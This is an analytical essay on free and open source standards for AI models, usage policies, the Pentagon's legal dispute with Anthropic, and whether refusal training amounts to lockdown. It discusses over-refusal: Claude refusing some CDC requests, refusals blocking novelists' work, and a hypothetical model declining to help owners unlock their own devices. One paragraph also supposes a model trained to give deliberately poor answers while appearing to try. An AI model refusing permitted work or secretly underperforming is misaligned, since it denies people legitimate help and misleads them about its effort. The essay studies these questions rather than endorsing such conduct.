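The table applies each set of criteria to a hosted model, to weights under a custom licence, and to a release with weights, data and code. The last two rows cover cases where the data is handled differently.

| What the developer provides | FSF's draft criteria | OSI's definition | SFC's ideal |
|---|---|---|---|
| A hosted model only | Nonfree | Not open source | Falls short |
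| Weights under a custom licence that forbids some uses, without the data | Nonfree | Not open source | Falls short |
| Weights, code and all the data, under free licences | Free | Open source | Could meet it, if it is a programming assistant with the other features |
| The same, but the data includes web pages that others may not reuse | Nonfree | Open source, with full data information | Falls short |
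| Weights and code, with private medical records described but withheld | Nonfree, though using it may be excusable | Open source, with full data information | Falls short |

Most of these entries are inferences from the criteria, since the organisations have commented on only a few models. The FSF rejected Llama 3.1's licence, and the OSI's volunteers found that Llama 2, Grok, Phi-2 and Mixtral did not meet the OSI definition because of missing components, their legal terms or both. Pythia, OLMo, Amber, CrystalCoder and T5 passed, and BLOOM would probably have passed with a different licence. The OSI described these results as part of developing the definition and does not certify models.

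An Apache licence on the weights alone would not make the model in the second row open source AI, since its data would still be missing. Many popular models that McDuff and colleagues or Chae and colleagues would count as having open source licences may therefore not meet the OSI's definition of open source AI. The three organisations disagree only about developers who have already published far more than their weights.

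Mozilla's *A New Approach to Open Source AI* (2026), by its president Mark Surman, presents a framework that he wrote with researchers and others. The framework treats openness as a gradient, so a system can have open weights and closed data, and it does not prescribe one correct level for every system. This describes the second row more usefully than "nonfree" does, but it sets no minimum level of openness for a buyer to require.

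Users need both a model's files and permission to change the model. The OSI's definition includes the freedom to modify a system "to change its output". A licence that forbade removing refusal training would apparently not meet the definition, though the definition allows developers to publish models that refuse requests.

A California bill, SB 1000, tested how far advocates would insist on this freedom. It would require AI providers to end a licensee's right to use a system if they knew the licensee had modified it so that it no longer complied with the state's AI transparency law. GitHub, Mozilla and others opposed the bill. Kuhn defended it on the SFC's blog in July 2026, arguing that no widely used system is anywhere near FOSS, so there was no freedom for the bill to take away. He added that permissive licences let distributors add terms, and that the GPL already provides for conflicts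 with other legal duties. His argument shows that such licences could coexist with the law, but not that the resulting model would be free, because a user who loses her licence for making a forbidden change is not free to modify the model for any purpose.

### Withholding as a restriction

The FSF holds that a developer who keeps a model on a server restricts its users even without forbidding them anything, because they depend on the model for their computing and have nothing they can inspect or change. A developer who publishes the weights without the data gives users more control, but the FSF still regards the missing data as a limit on their freedom. The SFC calls writing proprietary systems "undoubtedly an anti-social act".

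The OSI's definition governs only the use of a name, so it does not support such a strong conclusion. The OSI treats the responsible development and regulation of AI as a separate conversation.

None of the three sets of criteria covers the risk that someone could use published weights to cause serious harm. The FSF comes closest by allowing moral reasons for withholding material, but its example was the privacy of people in the training data. Someone could argue that a threat to people's lives is at least as good a reason. The FSF does not extend this allowance to weights in the texts discussed here, and even if it did, its reasoning about medical data implies that a model with withheld weights would still be nonfree.

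### The FSF's request to Anthropic

In March 2026 the FSF asked Anthropic to release its models. Authors had sued the company over books it downloaded from pirate libraries to train its models. As Boing Boing's *Free Software Foundation demands freedom from Anthropic, not money* recounts, the court ruled that the training was fair use but left the downloading for trial, and the parties settled for $1.5 billion.

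Anthropic's training data apparently included *Free as in Freedom*, a book about Stallman whose copyright the FSF holds. Slashdot's *FSF Threatens Anthropic Over Infringed Copyright* quotes a statement in which the FSF urged Anthropic and other developers to give users the complete training inputs, the model, the training settings and the source code. If the FSF joined a copyright lawsuit and found that Anthropic had violated its copyright and licence, it would "request user freedom as compensation". The headline's "threatens" is too strong, because the FSF also said that it had limited resources and had to pick its battles.

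The legal basis looks weak. The book is under the GNU Free Documentation License, a copyleft licence that lets anyone use the book for any purpose without paying. To extend that copyleft to Anthropic's weights, the FSF would have to show that the model is a version of the book and that Anthropic needed the licence despite the fair use ruling. A Slashdot commenter also pointed out that Anthropic's customers never receive the weights, so the company may not have distributed anything to them.

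The request is clearer as a statement of principle. At the 2025 talk, the speakers had said they did not want to help anyone use copyright to block the flow of information, but would use it to their advantage while it existed. Asking for the model instead of money is consistent with both positions.

### Using proprietary models to write free software

Many free software developers use proprietary models while they wait for one that meets these standards. Even Stallman, in a 2023 message, recalled no rule against Emacs features that connect to servers running unreleased code.

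In June 2026 the Software Freedom Conservancy (SFC) published fourteen recommendations for people who use AI to contribute to free and open source software. *LLM-Backed Generative AI Recommendations Published By SFC* (2026) begins with support for those who refuse to use these systems, and the SFC calls employers' orders to use them "unconscionable". It recommends that contributors who do use them review the results thoroughly, disclose which system they used, and archive their prompts as if these were part of the source code.

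In its eleventh recommendation, the SFC accepts proprietary models as "an appropriate strategic compromise" when they can massively speed up improvements to FOSS. It says that it detests proprietary tools, but that contributors have used them to advance software freedom for nearly fifty years. In the next recommendation, it asks people who have the skills to build better systems to make that work a high priority.

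Kuhn had made the underlying argument earlier that month in *Ethical and Moral Considerations in Proprietary Software Usage*, which asks when someone may use proprietary software to produce or improve copyleft software that people urgently need. Drawing on the movement's early history, he concluded, to his own surprise, that using proprietary software is sometimes a moral imperative, and that this often outweighs the duty to avoid it. The argument depends heavily on the urgency of the need, so it doesn't cover a programmer who merely wants to finish sooner. The SFC accordingly warns against turning to AI for every problem.

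The best evidence for the compromise comes from locked devices. In *My Keynote at SeaGL and LLM-gen-AI-assisted Reverse Engineering*, Gingerich (2026) describes a Zyxel network switch whose hardware people previously had to modify to install OpenWrt, a free operating system. Developers used AI to work out the software format the switch accepts, and owners can now install OpenWrt through the maker's web page in a couple of minutes. AI was used only for that step, and the switch runs code that people have reviewed over many years. In many similar projects, AI also wrote the replacement software, with little or no human review. Gingerich, who works for the SFC, agrees with the journalist Jason Koebler that this could leave important devices open to attack.

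## Usage policies of hosted models, and the Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic

Most of the proprietary models these programmers use run on a provider's servers. Stallman objected to that arrangement well before ChatGPT, and his objection would apply even if a provider placed no limits on how customers used its models.

### Your computing on someone else's server

Stallman calls the arrangement "service as a software substitute". In his 2010 essay "Who Does That Server Really Serve?", he applied the term to any service that does computing a person could do with her own copy of a program. Translating her own letter on a website qualifies, but buying a train ticket online does not, because the seller takes part in the transaction and the computing isn't hers alone. Stallman also exempted web search, since the user is looking through a collection that somebody else assembled.

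Stallman considers using a service in place of one's own software equivalent to running a nonfree program with spyware and a universal back door. Users have to send their data to the operator, who can read it without spyware and can change the program at any time without touching their computers. They don't even have a copy of the program, as users of a nonfree program do. Publishing the server's source code would not solve the problem, because users still could not change the copy that does their work. Stallman recommends that they run a free program on a computer they control.

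A hosted model fits this description when it edits a user's letter or debugs her code. Asking it for the date of a battle is closer to web search. By Stallman's reasoning, using a hosted model for editing or debugging is objectionable regardless of its usage policy. Even if the provider repealed the whole policy, it could still read her requests, replace the model overnight or close the service, so a campaign for more generous policies would not solve what he sees as the main problem. His essay predates chatbots of this kind, but its argument is easy to extend to them. His remedy is harder to follow than it was for word processors, because the most capable models need hardware that few people own, and their developers often don't publish copies.

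### Two limits in a military contract

In 2026 the most prominent opponent of a usage policy was the US military. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California recounts the dispute in its *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026). Defence and intelligence agencies had used Anthropic's model Claude since 2024, and from March 2025 the Pentagon used Claude Gov, a set of models for national security customers. Claude Gov's usage policy was looser than the public one and allowed, for example, offensive cyber operations. But it always prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare, in which weapons attack without human involvement.

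These limits existed only in the contract. Once Anthropic had supplied the model to the Pentagon or its contractors, it could not see their prompts, alter the model or shut it down. Claude Gov was therefore more like a program whose licence restricts its use than an ordinary hosted chatbot.

In autumn 2025 the Pentagon told Anthropic to remove its usage restrictions and make Claude available "for all lawful uses". Anthropic gave up most of them but kept two, on autonomous weapons and surveillance. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued that Claude was not reliable enough to run weapons by itself, and that AI allows kinds of surveillance that existing law was not written to address. Emil Michael, the under secretary who negotiated for the Pentagon, later said Anthropic had suggested that officials could call to request an exception. He took this to mean the company wanted a role in approving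 operations.

On 24 February 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth gave Anthropic three days to agree. If it refused, he would label it a "supply chain risk", or he might use the Defense Production Act to force it to supply Claude without the restrictions. The two threats are hard to reconcile, since the first implies that Claude is too dangerous to use and the second that it is essential.

Anthropic refused. On 27 February President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using its technology, and Hegseth announced that no military contractor could do any business with the company. The formal label followed on 3 March. Congress had created it in 2010 for adversaries who might sabotage military systems.

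Michael warned in his memo supporting the label that the Pentagon would be operating "a black box controlled by a hostile party" that might contain back doors. Free software advocates have made much the same complaint about proprietary programs for decades. They would have asked for the means to inspect and change the model, but the Pentagon asked for a contract with fewer limits, which would not have made the model any easier to inspect.

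### What the courts decided

The Pentagon had relied on two statutes, so on 9 March Anthropic filed two cases, one in San Francisco and one in the federal appeals court in Washington. In the San Francisco complaint, Anthropic accused the government of retaliating against it for its views and of ignoring procedures that Congress and the Constitution require (Beck, 2026, *Anthropic Sues Defense Department Over Supply Chain Risk Designation*).

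Judge Rita Lin in San Francisco issued a preliminary injunction on 26 March suspending the government's measures. The Washington court refused to suspend the other designation on 8 April. According to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*, the court weighed a "relatively contained" financial risk to one company against having judges manage how the military obtains AI during a war.

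Lin issued her final ruling on 27 August. To prove retaliation, Anthropic had to show that it had engaged in protected speech, that the government's response would deter an ordinary person from speaking, and that the speech was a substantial motive for that response. Lin found that it had shown all three. She relied heavily on the memo in which Michael complained of Anthropic's "increasingly hostile manner through the press". She also noted that on 4 March, the day after the formal designation, Michael had emailed Amodei that they were "very close" to a deal.

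The government replied that it would have done the same if Anthropic had refused without speaking publicly. Lin answered that the limits had been in force for two years while the Pentagon gave the company security clearance and praised its work. Her reading is persuasive, but the same memo lists Anthropic's insistence on contract terms stricter than the law among the reasons the company's risk had increased. This gives some support to the government's claim that it objected to the refusal and not the publicity.

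Lin's order permanently blocks the label but leaves the Pentagon free to choose another supplier, MeriTalk reported. She declined to decide whether the government had discriminated against Anthropic's viewpoint. EFF's *Judge Rules DOD Unlawfully Retaliated Against Anthropic* (2026) welcomed the result but acknowledged that she had left open the broader question of whether a company's choices about how people may use its technology are protected speech.

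Four weeks later, however, the Washington court upheld the parallel designation. Defense News' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026) reports that on 25 September two of the three judges found it reasonable to label Anthropic a risk after the company refused to allow the two uses, and rejected the claim of retaliation. Judge Gregory Katsas, writing for the majority, cited the danger of "overly constrained AI models shutting down unexpectedly" and causing operations to fail. Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented over whether Anthropic met the statute's definition of a supply chain risk.

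Katsas's worry is hard to reconcile with the evidence in San Francisco, where the government did not dispute that Anthropic has no way to shut down a deployed model. A model can still decline a task because of its training, without anyone at the company intervening. In 2025 the ordinary commercial version of Claude refused some requests from the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, and Anthropic had to work with the agency and its partners to fix this. The worry is therefore fair about refusal training, but it has little to do with the two contract terms, because deleting them would not have changed how the model behaved.

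One designation is therefore blocked and the other stands. On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full Washington court to rehear its case. It argued that the decision exposes American companies to punishment for refusing Pentagon demands, according to Law360's *Anthropic Urges DC Circ. To Revisit Defense Supply Risk Ban*. The court had not decided by 20 November, when Morse (2026) predicted in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?* that it would probably agree to rehear the case, based on three earlier cases in which it had reversed rulings that favoured the executive. The government was expected to fight Lin's ruling in San Francisco, according to Michigan Public's *Judge says Pentagon's measures against Anthropic were 'illegal and baseless'* (2026).

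### The argument that Claude's safeguards are speech

EFF supported Anthropic in both courts through amicus briefs, which are arguments from outsiders to a case. It filed them jointly with the Foundation for Individual Rights and Expression (FIRE), a free speech group; the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank; Chamber of Progress, a technology industry coalition; and the First Amendment Lawyers Association. The version they gave Lin in June is FIRE's *Brief of Amici Curiae the Foundation for Individual Rights and Expression* (2026).

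The groups begin by claiming that Claude is "fundamentally expressive" because it answers questions and produces text. Anthropic's staff decided how it would do so by choosing its training data and training it to judge its own answers against a written set of principles, which the company calls a constitution. When Claude refuses to produce material that exploits children, for example, it is following constraints that the staff gave it. The groups conclude that the model's values are the staff's expressive choices, and they treat the usage policy as a further statement of those values.

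The groups also cite *Moody v. NetChoice*, a 2024 Supreme Court case about social media companies. The Court held that a business can be exercising free speech when it decides which messages to carry, and that the government may not force it to present views it would rather leave out. From this the groups argue that the government cannot make a company run its model without safeguards, just as it cannot tell a newspaper which articles to print. They respond to the objection that nobody at Anthropic writes or reads Claude's answers by saying that Claude works only because it follows "human editorial directions", and that changing those directions changes its answers.

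The groups infer from this that ordering Anthropic to remove a safeguard would be compelled speech, since Claude would then express things the company does not want expressed. They add that the order could also be compelled silence if the safeguard had blocked requests to unmask anonymous critics of the government. The government would have to justify such an order under strict scrutiny, the hardest test in free speech law, and the groups say that invoking national security does not lower the standard.

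The brief argues retaliation separately, and Lin needed only that argument. The claim that the safeguards are themselves speech would still have mattered a great deal if she had accepted it, because she and the Washington judges disagreed about whether the Pentagon was punishing Anthropic for its public statements. If the safeguards are speech, the Pentagon was punishing speech whether it acted because of those statements or because of the safeguards.

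Some lawyers who sympathise with Anthropic do not think the limits are speech. Dorf on Law's *Is the Government Punishing Anthropic for Speech?* (2026) calls the company's stance principled, "even noble", but argues that "the refusal itself is not speech". It compares Anthropic to Hobby Lobby, the retailer that objected to covering some contraception in its employees' health insurance. Hobby Lobby explained its refusal at length but relied mainly on a religious freedom statute, because giving reasons for refusing to do something does not turn the refusal into speech. The post makes an exception for people whom the government would force to create expression to order.

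*The First Amendment Argument Anthropic Didn't Make* (Özden, 2026) explores that exception. In *303 Creative*, the Supreme Court held that Colorado could not make a designer create wedding websites for same-sex couples. The argument depended on the websites being custom work rather than a standard package that anybody could buy. The joint brief calls Claude Gov "a bespoke product", which helps the comparison, but Anthropic had already built Claude Gov by 2026, and the Pentagon was asking to put it to more uses.

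The main weakness of the compelled speech argument in this case is that the two limits were, as Lin found, purely contractual, so removing them would not change what Claude writes. In March, EFF (2026) described the dispute as being about forcing a company "to rewrite its code". The groups' argument would be much stronger against an order to retrain the model. They read Hegseth's call for a "more patriotic service" as a demand of that kind, but in the negotiations the Pentagon proposed a clause about lawful use.

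The newspaper comparison is open to doubt even for an order to retrain a model. In a separate opinion in *Moody*, Justice Amy Coney Barrett asked whether a company is still expressing itself when it leaves decisions about content to an AI tool. Unlike an editor, who approves each article, a developer shapes a model's tendencies and learns what it wrote only afterward, if at all.

If courts did accept the argument, it would protect developers from legislatures as well as from the military. A law requiring every model to refuse certain requests would face the same objection, and the joint brief cites a law review article suggesting that mandatory training principles could be compelled speech. A law requiring providers to let adults switch filters off would also face it, which should trouble anyone who hopes for legislation giving users more control over hosted models. The groups do not discuss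 this last consequence, which is an inference from their reasoning.

### Other groups' briefs

The American Civil Liberties Union and the Center for Democracy & Technology, a digital civil liberties group, defended Anthropic on narrower grounds. They filed their brief in the Washington court on 16 March (ACLU and CDT, 2026). In its announcement, the ACLU describes the brief as a defence of Anthropic's "public advocacy" for limits on military AI, which the First Amendment protects. Most of the argument is that this advocacy matters because AI can assemble scattered data into a detailed picture of someone's life, and because privacy law lets agencies buy data that they would need a warrant to collect. The ACLU does not claim in the announcement that a model's design is speech. CDT's Samir Jain said only that companies like Anthropic are "well within their rights" to push back.

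This position is closer to Lin's decision, and it lets the two groups defend a company that criticises the Pentagon without saying what a provider may forbid its other customers to do.

Four groups, including the digital rights organisation Access Now and the Center for Constitutional Rights, filed a brief supporting neither side. According to *Breaking Down Amicus Briefs in Anthropic’s Fight with the Pentagon* (Lima-Strong and Hendrix, 2026), the brief argued that the military's use of Claude to select targets was already illegal because it left people too little time to check the targets, and it accused the Pentagon and Anthropic of jointly committing war crimes. On that view, Anthropic's limits were far too weak, and the dispute over two clauses distracted from what the contract allowed. Lima-Strong and Hendrix describe no briefs from the FSF, the SFC, the OSI or Mozilla.

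### The customer, the use and the vendor

EFF has spent much of its history opposing companies that tell customers what they may do with technology, but it backed Anthropic when Anthropic restricted the Pentagon's use of its models. Whether these positions are consistent depends on which feature of the case explains EFF's support, and changing one feature at a time helps to separate the possible explanations.

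EFF's legal argument depends on the customer being a government, because the First Amendment restrains only governments. If Anthropic had refused to help a supermarket chain track its shoppers, and the chain had responded by cancelling its contract and criticising Anthropic in public, EFF would probably still have approved of the refusal, but nobody could have brought a First Amendment case.

If Anthropic had instead forbidden the Pentagon to use Claude for payroll, and Hegseth had responded in the same way, the joint brief's reasoning would still fully apply, since it does not depend on whether the company's values are good. But EFF's political case would fail. In March, EFF called it "entirely reasonable" for Anthropic "or any other company" to insist on guardrails, but it based that judgement on the government's record of illegal surveillance and the lack of adequate laws, neither of which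 would justify a ban on payroll use.

EFF does not argue that vendors have a general right to control their customers. In its September statement, it objects to leaving Americans' privacy to "the whims of private companies" and warns that Anthropic might itself allow some surveillance under certain conditions. The brief's legal theory is much broader than these concerns. An app store could use the same theory by claiming that its choice of apps reflects its values, and EFF would have to explain why Apple's review of apps differs from Anthropic's safeguards. EFF could reasonably answer that Apple's rules apply to a device that somebody else owns, but the brief does not make that argument.

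Freedom 0, however, makes no exception for armies or surveillance. By this standard, the Pentagon's demand to use Claude for anything lawful was close to what every user should have. Thayer (2026), in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court’s Ruling*, makes a related case for the customer on behalf of the America First Policy Institute, a conservative think tank. He accepts that a company may criticise the government and decline its business, but he objects to the uncertainty that arises when the supplier of a system the military relies on "reserves control over lawful military uses".

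The resemblance to freedom 0 is limited, because the Pentagon wanted an unrestricted right to run the model for itself and did not ask for anyone's right to study, change or share it. Freedom 0 also does not imply that a government may ruin a developer who refuses to grant it. Someone who follows the FSF's reasoning could consistently say that Anthropic's terms make Claude nonfree, that its limits on surveillance are decent, and that the blacklisting was an abuse of power. These are deductions from the FSF's principles, not positions it took in the case.

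### EFF's appeal to Congress

EFF's testimony in June 2026 suggests a way to reconcile these positions. Besides asking Congress to regulate such conflicts, Guariglia proposed two measures that would restrict the government regardless of what its suppliers say. The first is the Fourth Amendment Is Not For Sale Act, which the House of Representatives passed in 2024 by 219 votes to 199. It would stop agencies from buying personal data that they would otherwise need a warrant to get. The second is reform of Section 702 of the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act, under which the National Security Agency makes companies hand over communications and the FBI has searched Americans' messages without a warrant.

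He considers this urgent because privacy used to depend partly on how much work it took to follow one person, which kept agencies from following everyone. A language model can now infer that someone belongs to a particular mosque from her web visits, her reactions to the mosque's posts and her phone's location during services, and it can do the same for very large numbers of people.

Neither law mentions usage policies, and both would bind an agency whether it used Claude, a rival's model or an open-weight model on its own computers, where no provider could object. That makes them much harder to avoid than a clause in one company's contract. Hegseth told Anthropic that he had many other suppliers who had never raised its concerns, and Microsoft pointed out in its brief that the Pentagon had reached terms with OpenAI. Both laws would also leave freedom 0 intact, since that freedom does not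 exempt anyone from the law.

Stallman's example of torture shows that a state that wants to do something will be slow to outlaw it. Congress has not passed the Not For Sale Act, and EFF treats company guardrails as a stopgap until it does. In its March statement, EFF said that the job of protecting privacy had fallen to large technology companies, "something no one wants". The two measures also don't cover autonomous weapons, one of the two uses Anthropic refused to allow.

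In the same testimony, Guariglia opposed legislation that would require companies to get the government's permission to develop and release models. EFF wants the law to control how officials use AI, but it is much warier of letting officials control what developers make.

### Account bans and rival models

Most people restricted by a usage policy are civilians. A provider might close a customer's account after its filters mistakenly flagged her novel as a threat. Many providers also forbid customers from using a model's output to train a competing model.

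The arguments in the Anthropic case give these customers very little help. A private provider does not violate the First Amendment by banning somebody, and on the joint brief's theory it may be exercising its own First Amendment rights. The Santa Clara Principles, which EFF, CDT and the ACLU's Northern California affiliate helped write in 2018, are more useful to them. Under the principles, social media companies should tell people why they have removed a post or suspended an account and offer a real chance to appeal, but they remain free to set their own rules. Applied to a hosted model, the principles would give the novelist an explanation and a human reviewer, but no right to the service. That application is an inference, since the groups wrote the principles for platforms that publish what users post.

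Bans on training competing models are harder to defend with EFF's arguments about Anthropic. EFF justified the Pentagon limits by the threat of surveillance and the gap in the law, while these bans protect the provider's sales. They are plainly unacceptable under freedom 0, and they could directly obstruct the free software movement. The SFC has asked skilled programmers to build better systems than the proprietary ones, but a programmer who tried to do so by training a free model on a hosted model's answers might lose her account.

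## Whether training a model to refuse is a form of lockdown

A programmer who runs an open-weight model on her own computer has no account to lose, but the model may still decline her request, because its refusal training came with the weights. People who have campaigned against locked phones may feel they have seen this before. Their argument would run as follows:

- A lock is wrong because it stops owners from using their machines as they choose.
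- A model that refuses a request stops its user from using her machine as she chooses.
- So training a model to refuse is a form of lockdown, and it is wrong for the same reason.

The strongest statement of this argument is Eric Hartford's 2023 essay *Uncensored Models*. Hartford makes open models such as Dolphin, and by then he had begun publishing versions of other people's models that refuse far less often. "It's my computer, it should do what I want," he writes. His toaster, car, lighter and knife all do what he wants, and he sees no reason why a model running on his computer should decide for itself whether to answer him.

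Hartford's other reasons do not depend on ownership. The models he altered were trained on ChatGPT's answers and learned its refusals, along with what he considers the outlook of American popular culture. He thinks Democrats, Republicans, Christians and Muslims should each have a model of their own. He also points out that refusals obstruct legitimate work, such as writing a novel whose villains torture and murder people. He argues that anyone who wants to give a model her own values has to start from one that doesn't already have somebody else's. In a comment on the essay, a reader asks how Hartford could recognise a biased answer, and whether removing it would only introduce a different bias. That is a fair objection to his point about culture, but it does not affect his claim about ownership.

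Hartford concedes that it is "unarguably a good thing" for popular public chatbots to resist dangerous questions, and he thinks OpenAI's training is fairly good for general purposes. He objects to refusals in the copy on his own computer, where he holds the user responsible for what they do with the output. He also asked OpenAI's GPT-4 to write a rebuttal to his essay, which he published in *GPT-4's rebuttal to Uncensored Models*. The rebuttal raises the main objection, that he overlooked the risk of misuse, but Hartford declares his own argument stronger. Holding users responsible establishes whom to blame after a model is misused, but it does not make misuse less likely.

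### Whose machine it is

The comparison with a locked phone fails for hosted models, where most people encounter refusals, because the provider owns the computer and has the only copy of the weights. A customer whose request is refused has not lost control of her own machine. Stallman's objection to relying on someone else's server would apply even if the model never refused anything.

The argument applies to people who hold a copy of the weights and control the machine that runs them, whether or not they own the hardware. Someone who rents a server and loads an open-weight model onto it can choose the model, replace it and change it, so her position is much closer to Hartford's than to that of a ChatGPT customer.

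### A barrier, or part of the program

When an iPhone blocks an unapproved app, a check stops the owner from running a program that her hardware could run. An open-weight model that refuses a request, by contrast, is the program the owner wanted to run. Her computer carries out exactly the calculations that the weights specify, and the result is a refusal. Nothing prevents her from running a different model instead.

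Under the GNU Project's account of freedom 0, a program may reject sensible inputs as long as users can change it. Stallman also holds that developers have no obligation to provide features for activities they disapprove of. Both positions support the view that training a model to refuse is not in itself a form of lockdown.

Doctorow's talks contain a better argument for calling refusals a lock. He stressed that a computer sold as an "appliance" is a complete computer with blocking software added. A refusing model can look similar, since it may have learned the answer from its original training data before its developer trained it not to give that answer. Hartford's toaster comparison works best when it distinguishes this kind of blocking from leaving out a feature. A toaster's owner wouldn't complain that it can't boil water, but would have a grievance if it were designed to reject rye bread.

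However, a model usually learns to refuse at the same stage of training as it learns to answer questions at all. Before that stage, it mostly continues whatever text it receives, so refusal training does not restrict an assistant that already complied with every request. Hartford also had to train his models to be helpful. He chose different examples from the original developers, but his models' compliance is as much a product of training as the original models' refusals.

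Refusals are also usually more visible to the user than locks. Doctorow warned that a maker has to hide blocking software from the owner, or she will remove it. A developer could instead train a model to give deliberately poor answers on some subjects while appearing to do its best. An owner could not easily detect that, and Doctorow's objection to Sony's hidden software would apply to it much more directly than to an open refusal. This extends his reasoning to a case he did not discuss.

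### Whether the owner can change it

The free software movement's idea of lockdown covers restrictions on changing software as well as on running it. TiVo owners, for example, could read and edit their recorder's code, but the recorder would not run the modified version. Ordinary open-weight models have no such check, so anyone who holds the weights can try further training, which can alter a model's refusals, without needing a key.

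The same refusals would become part of a real lockdown if a company sold a phone with a built-in model and the phone loaded only weights the company had signed. The GNU Project's objection to tivoization would then apply almost word for word. It would apply equally if the model never refused anything, because the objection is to the signature check.

A law could also forbid an owner to change a model. Under California's SB 1000, the transparency bill that Bradley Kuhn of the SFC defended, a provider that discovers a forbidden change must end the licence within 72 hours, according to the text Kuhn quotes. The licensee must then stop using every copy, though the provider has no duty to look for violations. The bill protects features that tell people when they are dealing with AI output, not refusals. But a legislature could protect refusals in the same way, and owners would then be technically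 able to change their models but not legally allowed to. Kuhn's support for the bill suggests that he would tolerate some legal limits on modifying a model, at least while the popular models are proprietary anyway.

### The developer's own expression

A developer can reply that refusals are its own speech. Kit Walsh, who directs EFF's work on AI and access to knowledge, told Mashable that AI output typically reflects "protected expressive choices of the many human beings involved" in shaping it. EFF and its allies later built on this idea in their brief for Anthropic.

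If courts accept this reply, it would defeat a law forcing developers to publish models that comply with requests. It does not answer Hartford, because the First Amendment protects developers from the government, not from their customers. An owner who retrains her copy of a model does not prevent the developer from publishing the original, just as a reader who cuts up a newspaper does not censor it. The developer can therefore be free to release a model that refuses while the owner is free to change it. These positions would conflict only if the developer claimed a right to control the owner's copy, or if the owner claimed a right to receive a different model.

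The claim about expression is also weaker for some refusals than for others. A company that writes principles for its model and trains it to follow them has made deliberate choices. But the models Hartford altered refused requests because their developers had trained them on another company's output, so it is hard to describe those refusals as a message their developers wanted to convey. Walsh's word "typically" allows for such cases.

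### When a government dictates what a model says

A person who dislikes one developer's refusals can try another developer's model. Switching does not help if the government requires the same behaviour from every developer, so digital rights groups have treated government demands as a separate and more serious problem.

In July 2025 President Trump signed an order on "woke AI" in federal agencies. The Star's *Trump's order to block 'woke' AI in government* (2025) describes it as the US government's first explicit attempt to shape the ideological behaviour of AI. Companies with federal contracts would have to prove that their language models are free of supposed ideological biases, and the order lists diversity, equity and inclusion among these.

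EFF called the order a blatant attempt at censorship. It accepted that the government may choose to buy only services that reflect its own views, but argued that officials may not use that power to influence what the public can get. It expected companies to change their models to win lucrative government contracts and then pass the changes on to everyone, including the 60% of Americans who, by its figure, get information from language models. A company could avoid this by training a separate version for the government, as Anthropic did for national security customers. Smaller developers may find that too expensive, and would then find it hard to keep the government's requirements from affecting what the public gets.

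In the same statement, EFF defends developers' efforts to reduce racial and gender bias, arguing that biased models are also less accurate. It cites the image generator Stable Diffusion, which gave darker skin to 80% of the prison inmates it drew, although people of colour make up less than half of US prisoners. Reducing bias is not the same as refusing requests, but both involve a developer training a model away from what it would otherwise produce, which EFF evidently does not regard as wrong in itself.

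### Age checks for chatbots

Some governments want to control who may use a model as well as what it produces. The GUARD Act, a US Senate bill, would keep minors from using certain chatbots. Duball reports in *US Senate Judiciary tees up AI chatbot, companion safety debate* that the Senate Judiciary Committee approved it unanimously.

EFF mainly objects to the bill because companies can exclude minors only by checking everybody. When the bill still covered nearly every public chatbot, EFF called it a surveillance and censorship regime and warned that it could require age gates even for search engines that use AI. Fight for the Future (2026), another digital rights group, called it "a Trojan horse for universal online ID checks". Senators then narrowed it to "AI companions", meaning systems that keep up a persistent character or invite emotional disclosures.

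EFF welcomed the change in May 2026 but still opposed the bill. Companies would have to link users to financial records or age-verified accounts, and many Americans do not have the documents needed for this. The maximum fine had also risen from $100,000 to $250,000 per violation. EFF predicted that small developers would respond by blocking younger users or disabling conversational features, even where a parent wanted a shy teenager to practise talking. In August EFF (2026) repeated its objection to age verification in a letter to the Senate Commerce Committee about a group of bills, including the Youth AI Privacy Act.

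EFF acknowledged that some chatbots had behaved in troubling ways with vulnerable users, and it asked for enforcement against bad actors and stronger privacy law. It did not say that developers should stop training companion chatbots to avoid harmful conversations. Such training does not require users to show identity documents, so the objection to age checks does not apply to it.

### Tools that imitate real people

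The NO FAKES Act, also before the US Senate, would create a new property right in a person's voice and likeness. It would make people liable for unauthorised digital replicas and for the tools that produce them. EFF's *NO FAKES Act* (2025) concedes that deceptive replicas can do harm, such as by making someone appear to endorse a product, and accepts that Congress might fill gaps in existing law with targeted fixes.

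The clause on tools covers products designed primarily to make unauthorised replicas, or that have little other commercial use. EFF argued that an accusation alone could force a developer to defend a tool, which would give rights holders the "veto power on innovation" they had long sought in copyright disputes. The free speech group FIRE thinks the clause could cover open-source developers whose models occasionally produce a voice or face that resembles a real person's. The Cato Institute notes that the clause survived the committee's revisions in 2026.

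In June 2026 EFF joined nine other groups, including the ACLU, CDT and Fight for the Future, in asking the committee not to advance the bill. The groups worried mostly about platforms, which could face penalties of up to $750,000 per work for misjudging whether something was satire. EFF's *Tell Congress* (2026) adds that the bill targets "speech, tools, and innovation" and neglects privacy, which EFF considers the real concern.

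Although the bill does not order anyone to train a model to refuse, a cautious developer might well train one to decline every request involving a named person, including requests for cartoons of politicians. The user would see an ordinary refusal and could not tell that it came from the developer's fear of a lawsuit. This is an inference from EFF's warnings about filters and over-removal, but it shows how hard it can be to separate a developer's own choices from the government's.

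### A model that would not help open a locked device

Refusals look much more like lockdown when people use AI to gain control of devices they own, a use the SFC has described. Gingerich reported in November 2026 that owners were gaining control of more and more devices whose makers had tried to prevent it, and that almost every report he saw mentioned help from a language model. Besides the Zyxel network switch, his examples include a guitar amplifier, other music equipment, the Nintendo Switch 2 and the software that starts up Meta's Quest headset.

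Suppose the developers working on the Zyxel switch had asked a model to help them understand its software format, and the model had declined because the task looked like hacking. The switch would have stayed locked for most of its owners, who would still have had to modify the hardware to unlock it. The refusal would have protected Zyxel's lock, even though Zyxel played no part in the refusal and the model's developer had no particular wish to help Zyxel.

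A model that refuses to help an owner bypass a device's lock is withholding help, not adding a restriction, much as a locksmith who declines to open a front door has not locked it. But the effect depends on how many other models will help. If every capable model refused such requests, owners without rare skills would be about as stuck as they are under section 1201's ban on circumvention tools. That ban also gives providers a reason to train models to refuse, since a company might fear that its model would count as an illegal tool. No court appears to have decided whether it would.

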